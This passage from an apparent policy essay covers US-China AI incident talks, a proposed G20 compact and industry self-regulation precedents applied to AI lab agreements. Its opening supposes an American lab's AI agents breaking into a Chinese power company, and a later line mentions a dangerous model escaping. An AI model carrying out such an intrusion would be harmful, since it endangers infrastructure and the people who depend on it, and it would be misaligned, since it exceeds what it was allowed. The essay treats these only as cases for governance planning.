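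The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American lab's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Washington would need to assure Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a fund manager asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end.

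Governments also need to hear about incidents before they can warn each other. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led by Chinese institutions, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Congress has not required labs to report incidents to the federal government, so for now US warnings to other governments would depend heavily on what labs volunteer and on state laws.

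Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he announced an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the same interview he said that humans should be involved in any military decision, which is a much broader rule. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so there is no text that shows which version the leaders accepted.

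The US and Chinese governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in an AFP report carried by The Straits Times.

Britain wants a wider agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already said in September that he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to broker one (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

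- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails resemble duties that several labs have already accepted, so governments might agree on them fairly easily. None of the four explicitly limits the speed of development. The first could imply a limit if developers could not show that people can intervene, but governments would first have to agree on what counts as adequate control.

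Burnham hopes that G20 members will sign the compact at their November 2027 summit, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He also said that waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A treaty would take even longer. If countries signed one at that summit and then took as long to ratify it as the EU took to ratify the Council of Europe's convention, they would finish in about July 2029.

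Trump is the most obvious obstacle to the compact. VOA reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit. G20 leaders normally adopt joint statements by consensus, so Britain may have to weaken the compact to get his support or go ahead without the United States, where most of the leading labs are based. An agreement among the other countries could still affect American labs through the rules of the markets where they sell.

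### Which steps would need ratification?

| Step | Likely form | Approval needed in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Political arrangement or executive agreement | The president's |
| Exchange of testing methods | Arrangement between government agencies | The administration's |
| Manchester Compact | Probably a political declaration | The president's; the Senate's or both chambers' if it became a binding treaty or a similar agreement |
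| Binding limits on military AI | Treaty or an agreement approved by law | Two-thirds of the senators present, or both chambers |
| Joint limit on frontier training, with inspections | Treaty or an agreement approved by law, plus a statute | The same, and a law that binds the labs |

The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in June 1963 is a close precedent for the incident channel. They created it through a memorandum that took effect when their representatives signed it, without a Senate vote. The United States and China could use the same kind of memorandum and have the incident channel working within weeks if they agreed on its rules.

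The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires a president to have a treaty or authorisation from Congress before committing the United States to reduce or limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. President Nixon submitted his 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on missile numbers to both chambers, which approved it. A ban on certain autonomous weapons would probably count as a limit on armaments, but a promise to keep humans in control of military decisions might not.

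Even if the president could agree to a joint limit on training without Congress, making private labs comply would in practice require Congress to pass a law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspectors into private chemical plants, also needed such a law. The Senate consented to the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to American companies until October 1998. For those 18 months, the United States had accepted the treaty's duties but lacked the domestic law to carry out many of them. Labs could use such a gap to keep training, so Congress would do better to pass the law at the same time as the agreement.

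## What makes a collective agreement last?

Competitors keep an agreement if each expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Outside enforcement has helped American nuclear operators and the clothing brands that buy from Bangladesh keep safety agreements going for years. The American chemical industry's programme had no outside enforcement in the 1990s, and its members cut pollution no faster than non-members.

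### The incentive to keep a promise

Suppose two labs promise to slow down, and each decides every quarter whether to comply. If both comply, each earns 3 points a quarter. If neither does, each earns 1. A lab that cheats while its rival complies earns 5, and the rival earns nothing. Cheating earns more in any one quarter, but the rival will stop complying once it finds out. Assume the rival never complies again, which game theorists call a grim strategy.

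Whether cheating pays in the long run depends on d, the weight a lab gives to the next quarter compared with this one. If d is 0.9, a point next quarter is worth 0.9 points now. If the rival takes k quarters to detect the cheating, the cheater earns 5 in each of those quarters and 1 in every quarter after that. Complying for good pays at least as well when

3/(1 − d) ≥ [5(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏ]/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d leaves 3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, so the lab complies when

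dᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Quarters until detection (k) | Lowest d at which a lab complies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |

A lab with a discount factor (d) of 0.75 would comply if its rival could detect cheating within two quarters, but would cheat if detection took three. Faster inspection therefore lets less patient labs rely on each other.

A lab may also give the future little weight because it thinks the race will soon be over. Suppose it values next quarter's points at 95 per cent of this quarter's, but sees a 30 per cent chance each quarter that somebody will win outright, after which cooperation is worth nothing. Its d is then 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, and it will cheat unless its rival can catch it within one quarter. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent, d falls to about 0.48 and it will cheat even then. A lab that believes the first company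 to automate AI research will win for good is therefore a poor partner in a pacing agreement, even if its managers are otherwise patient.

A lab that carries out its threat to stop cooperating also drops from 3 points to 1, and a false alarm would end a useful agreement. If one of six labs punished another for breaking the agreement, the four other honest labs would suffer too. Labs could threaten a shorter suspension, but this would support only a less demanding agreement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, give an example in which two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. Threatening to suspend the treaty for two periods after a violation is enough to protect a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even the threat of permanent suspension can protect a cut of only about 37 per cent.

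### Chemical makers and the "velvet glove"

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

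The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for results. One practice required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check this. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but in the programme's first decade it never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Seoul commitments leave AI developers similar freedom over targets, since each lab sets its own risk thresholds.

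King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions that 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

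The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be large and well known, and were dirtier than others in the same branch of the industry. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up members' improvement, but much weaker evidence that it slowed them.

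The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards non-members. It may also have protected its members from scrutiny, because a heavy polluter could point to the same membership as a cleaner company. An AI lab with weak safeguards could use a shared safety pledge in the same way.

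In reply to the study, the association's representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The association later required its members to have their management systems independently certified. King has since written, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

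### Nuclear operators as inspectors and insurers

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO describes its methods in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Its inspection teams include staff on loan from other companies' plants, who know from experience where problems tend to occur. The teams compare each plant with standards that often go beyond the law, and INPO gives the plant an overall score.

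A bad evaluation can raise an operator's insurance premiums, because INPO shares its reports with the mutual insurance company to which its members belong. If an operator does not respond, INPO's chief executive approaches the operator's chief executive and, if necessary, its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the operator's membership. Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, in which case membership is voluntary only in theory.

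The operators also have a financial reason to watch one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, a major accident at one plant can require the operators of all the others to pay extra premiums. As the blogger Reddy points out, this gives every operator a stake in its competitors' safety. AI developers may all suffer if one of them causes a disaster, but no law requires them to share the cost.

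The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, has powers that INPO lacks. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If INPO learns that an operator has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

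The United States has not had a nuclear accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites MIT research which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. The government also tightened its own rules after the accident, so the improvement is not all due to INPO.

INPO also had an easier task than a similar body for AI would have. Most of its founding members were regulated utilities that did not compete for the same customers. Safety often pays for itself at these utilities, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive whom Camacho interviewed. An AI lab that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival, and might never learn whether it prevented an accident.

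### Clothing brands and binding arbitration

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. About 200 brands from more than 20 countries eventually joined, and the agreement covered over 1,600 suppliers, according to Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions. The brands paid for independent inspections and promised to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. They also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the work.

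The unions could enforce these promises. Disputes went first to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then go to arbitration, and national courts could enforce the result. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They argued that one brand had not made its suppliers fix hazards in time, leaving thousands of workers in danger, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*.

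The brands replied that the arbitrators had no power to hear the claims. The arbitrators rejected this on 4 September 2017 (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2017). One brand settled that December and the other in January 2018, for $2.3 million. The unions expected the two settlements to secure repairs at more than 200 factories (LALIVE, *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh*, 2018). The arbitrators closed the cases in July 2018, after the brands had met all the terms (IndustriALL, 2018). The brands' names remain secret, so the penalty did little damage to their reputations.

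Brands would have had little reason to bring such cases against each other, because each might have faced the same complaint next. The unions represented the people who would die if a building collapsed. No organisation with similar rights has signed the labs' pledges. A lab's employees or large customers could partly fill that role, though neither group represents everyone an unsafe model might harm.

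The original accord lasted five years. In 2018 about 190 brands signed a second agreement with the unions that kept binding arbitration. By then, Bangladeshi factory owners and the government wanted control of the inspections, and a court had ordered the accord's local office to close. After a settlement in 2019, a new council, with factory owners, brands and unions on its board, took over the inspections in June 2020. The brands and unions signed another binding agreement in 2021 and renewed it in 2023. The 2021 agreement allowed them to expand to other countries, starting with Pakistan.

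The brands' legal duties therefore outlasted the organisation that first monitored their compliance. The brands and unions had little choice but to give factory owners a say over inspections of their own buildings, because the inspectors needed permission to work in Bangladesh. An international agreement between AI labs would depend on host governments in the same way.

### Verification and penalties

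The three cases agree most clearly on verification. Responsible Care relied at first on companies' accounts of themselves, while INPO and the Bangladesh accord sent inspectors. Inspectors don't have to catch every violation to be useful. If they have a chance p of catching a cheating lab in any quarter, and the rival then stops cooperating for good, the lab complies when

d ≥ 1/(1 + p).

d must be at least 0.67 if the chance of detection each quarter is 50 per cent, and at least 0.83 if it is 20 per cent.

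Inspection makes companies with something to hide less likely to sign, even if they only want to protect trade secrets. INPO deals with this by keeping its reports confidential, but the public then has to trust INPO. Labs could not easily copy INPO's use of competitors' staff as inspectors, because an engineer from one lab might learn a rival's methods or release plans. Embedded evaluators who work for neither lab would avoid most of that problem.

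Penalties can hold an agreement together when the threat to stop cooperating is too weak. For a lab with a d of 0.4 whose rival detects cheating after one quarter, complying is worth 3/0.6, or 5 points, and cheating is worth 5 + 0.4/0.6, or about 5.7. The lab will cheat, but a fine of 1.7 points in the following quarter would make it comply. The fine could be smaller than the 2 extra points the lab earned by cheating because the lab would also lose its rival's cooperation.

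Penalties can deter companies from signing an agreement, as happened with the Bangladesh accord. Gap objected to its legal risks and Walmart to its dispute procedure. They and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable power to sue. The alliance also inspected factories and dropped suppliers that failed to improve, and it reported that its factories had completed more than 90% of their repairs by the end of 2018. Binding arbitration may therefore have been unnecessary for the first round of repairs. But the alliance closed that year, as its members had planned, while the accord's legal duties continued under new agreements. The six signatories of the White House accord accepted no penalties, which may be one reason they could sign so quickly.

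Someone must also be able to impose the penalty without the offender's consent. Under the world trade rules in force until 1995, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it. The World Trade Organization reversed this, so a ruling now stands unless every member agrees to reject it. Downs and colleagues doubt that countries would have accepted the deeper trade commitments of the time without stronger enforcement.

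Labs could arrange a penalty in advance. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests bonds that a lab would forfeit if a warning sign it had previously named appeared and it failed to act. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a specialised insurer, preferably owned by the labs, to cover catastrophic accidents. Such an insurer would have a reason to inspect its members, as the nuclear operators' insurer does. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business or encouraged box-ticking. He expects labs to set up this kind of insurer only if a law requires them to buy the cover.

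### Conditions for starting, leaving and changing

Requiring a minimum number of parties before an agreement takes effect protects the first company to sign from taking on duties alone. It can also leave every company waiting for others to join. In 2012 the American clothing company PVH signed an earlier safety agreement for Bangladesh that would begin only once four brands had joined. Only one other brand, the German retailer Tchibo, had signed by the time Rana Plaza collapsed, so the programme never started.

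An agreement that takes effect only once certain companies have signed can attract cautious labs, but it gives bargaining power to the last company needed. Negotiators can reduce that power by requiring a total market share instead of naming companies. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. An AI agreement could take effect once its signatories controlled a certain share of the computing power used for frontier training.

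The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, required two years' notice before a country could leave. When Japan announced its departure in December 1934, the United States and Britain therefore had until the end of 1936 to prepare. None of the three industry cases clearly tests notice before exit, but the Bangladesh accord's five-year term gave some of the same protection, since the unions could hold a brand to its promises until the term ended.

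In the game between two labs, requiring notice before withdrawal removes the reward for leaving openly if the notice period is at least as long as the rival needs to react. The lab that leaves never earns 5 points, because its rival stops complying at the same time. Notice doesn't stop a lab from cheating in secret, so it is useful only with verification. A long notice period would also discourage labs from joining if they fear a sudden advance by a competitor outside the agreement. Navies could tolerate two years because a battleship took about three years to build, but few labs would accept that when they release several models a year. A few months might still give rivals enough time to respond.

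The Bangladesh accord is also evidence for requiring members to get others' consent before weakening a commitment. The brands could not rewrite the accord without the unions' agreement, whereas chemical executives on the trade association's board controlled Responsible Care. Anthropic needed no other company's agreement when it dropped its general promise to pause. A consent rule would have made the promise harder to drop, but it might also have discouraged the company from making such a firm promise.

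A consent rule can also prevent improvements, as it did for the three labs stuck at a standard of 30, but majority voting might have kept the least enthusiastic of them from joining. The agreement might lose fewer signatures if an independent body could approve a weaker rule when the evidence justified it. A lab that found a test was useless could then drop it without persuading a competitor that benefited from the delay.

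### Legal backing

INPO is backed by a regulator that can close a plant, while the Bangladesh accord was a contract that courts could enforce. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", partly because competition law often limits how far companies can punish each other. A regulator also has power over companies that never signed, so the number of signatories matters less.

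Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed a body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Labs would submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join the authority, which can fine or expel them. An AI body with the same powers would be harder to leave than any pledge the labs have signed, but creating it would probably take an act of Congress.

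A contract doesn't need a new law, but it binds only labs that are willing to be sued if they break it. It could suit a small group of labs that want to rely on each other's commitments soon. They would still have to comply with competition law, since a court will not enforce an illegal agreement.

Legal backing can also weaken if an industry appears to be regulating itself well. Camacho reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If operators behave well partly because they fear the regulator, fewer inspections could gradually weaken their self-regulation.

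### Do lasting agreements simply ask for less?

Countries comply with most of their treaties, usually without much threat of punishment. Some scholars conclude that enforcement matters little, and that governments should respond to violations with technical help and clearer rules. Downs and colleagues object that compliance may be high because countries choose treaties that are easy to keep, just as a school orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may still play few wrong notes if it has switched to easier music.

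They call the missing measure "depth of cooperation", or how far a treaty makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. The 1979 SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty was more ambitious, and countries cheated more. The United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent.

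The repeated game gives the same result. Suppose a more demanding pledge raises the reward for mutual compliance from 3 points to 4 and the reward for cheating from 5 to 9, because the honest rival is further behind. If detection takes one quarter, the lowest d at which a lab complies rises from 0.5 to (9 − 4)/(9 − 1), or about 0.63. If detection takes three quarters, it rises from 0.79 to about 0.86. Labs that deepen an agreement without improving inspection or penalties should therefore expect more cheating.

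Some deep agreements have little enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that this was true of the treaties that cut missiles and conventional forces in Europe at the end of the Cold War. They doubt that these treaties are a good guide, because the Soviet political system was disappearing at the time. They are right to be cautious, but the cases show that countries sometimes accept deep limits because their interests have changed. A serious AI accident could change the labs' interests too.

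A high compliance rate is a poor measure of how much a safety pledge achieves. Suppose six labs would each test a new model for two weeks without any agreement. If the pledge is to test for three weeks, all six sign and keep it, which adds six weeks of testing in total. If the pledge is to test for eight weeks, only three sign, and one of them still tests for only two. The other two add twelve weeks in total, even though a third of the signatories broke the pledge.

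The shallow pledge might still be better if the greatest danger comes from the least careful lab. An extra week of testing there could prevent more harm than six extra weeks at a lab that was already cautious. Wide participation matters more for basic protections, such as securing a model against theft, because one careless company could let a dangerous model escape. Stricter commitments are more important than wide participation where each lab's extra work makes its own models safer, whatever the others do.

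Agreements can also start by requiring little and become stricter. Downs and colleagues cite economists who thought the Montreal Protocol largely recorded cuts that countries were already prepared to make. But in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main ozone-damaging chemicals, and the treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. The first version may have been worth having even if it changed little, because it gave governments a way to negotiate stricter ones.

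### When the technology changes

Terms that are hard to weaken can also become obsolete. INPO developed its standards around large conventional reactors, and several start-ups with smaller designs are reluctant to join. Camacho reports that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to the start-up Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to a framework that might not fit small reactors. INPO has invited newcomers to join a committee that can influence its methods.

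AI changes much faster than reactor design. Suppose labs agree to notify each other of any training run that uses more than 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and training a dangerous model currently takes 10²⁶. If better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds every year, training the same model would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations two years later. The labs could then train it without notifying anyone and still comply with the agreement.

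The Montreal Protocol lets its members update limits without renegotiating the whole treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a large majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members without a new round of ratification. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. AI labs would need reviews much more often, perhaps every six months. They might refuse to let rivals vote on their limits, but could be more willing to let technical experts set them within a range agreed in advance.

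Vague terms stay usable for longer than precise ones, and Mengesha notes that companies resist fixed triggers because they reduce managers' discretion. But vague terms make cheating harder to identify and can also discourage honest companies. In experiments where groups had to pay to avoid a shared disaster, contributions collapsed when players did not know how much was needed. Labs could instead agree to a precise, permanent duty to test and let the experts revise the tests. When it signed, a lab would know that it must submit each new model to the current tests, but not how demanding those tests might become.
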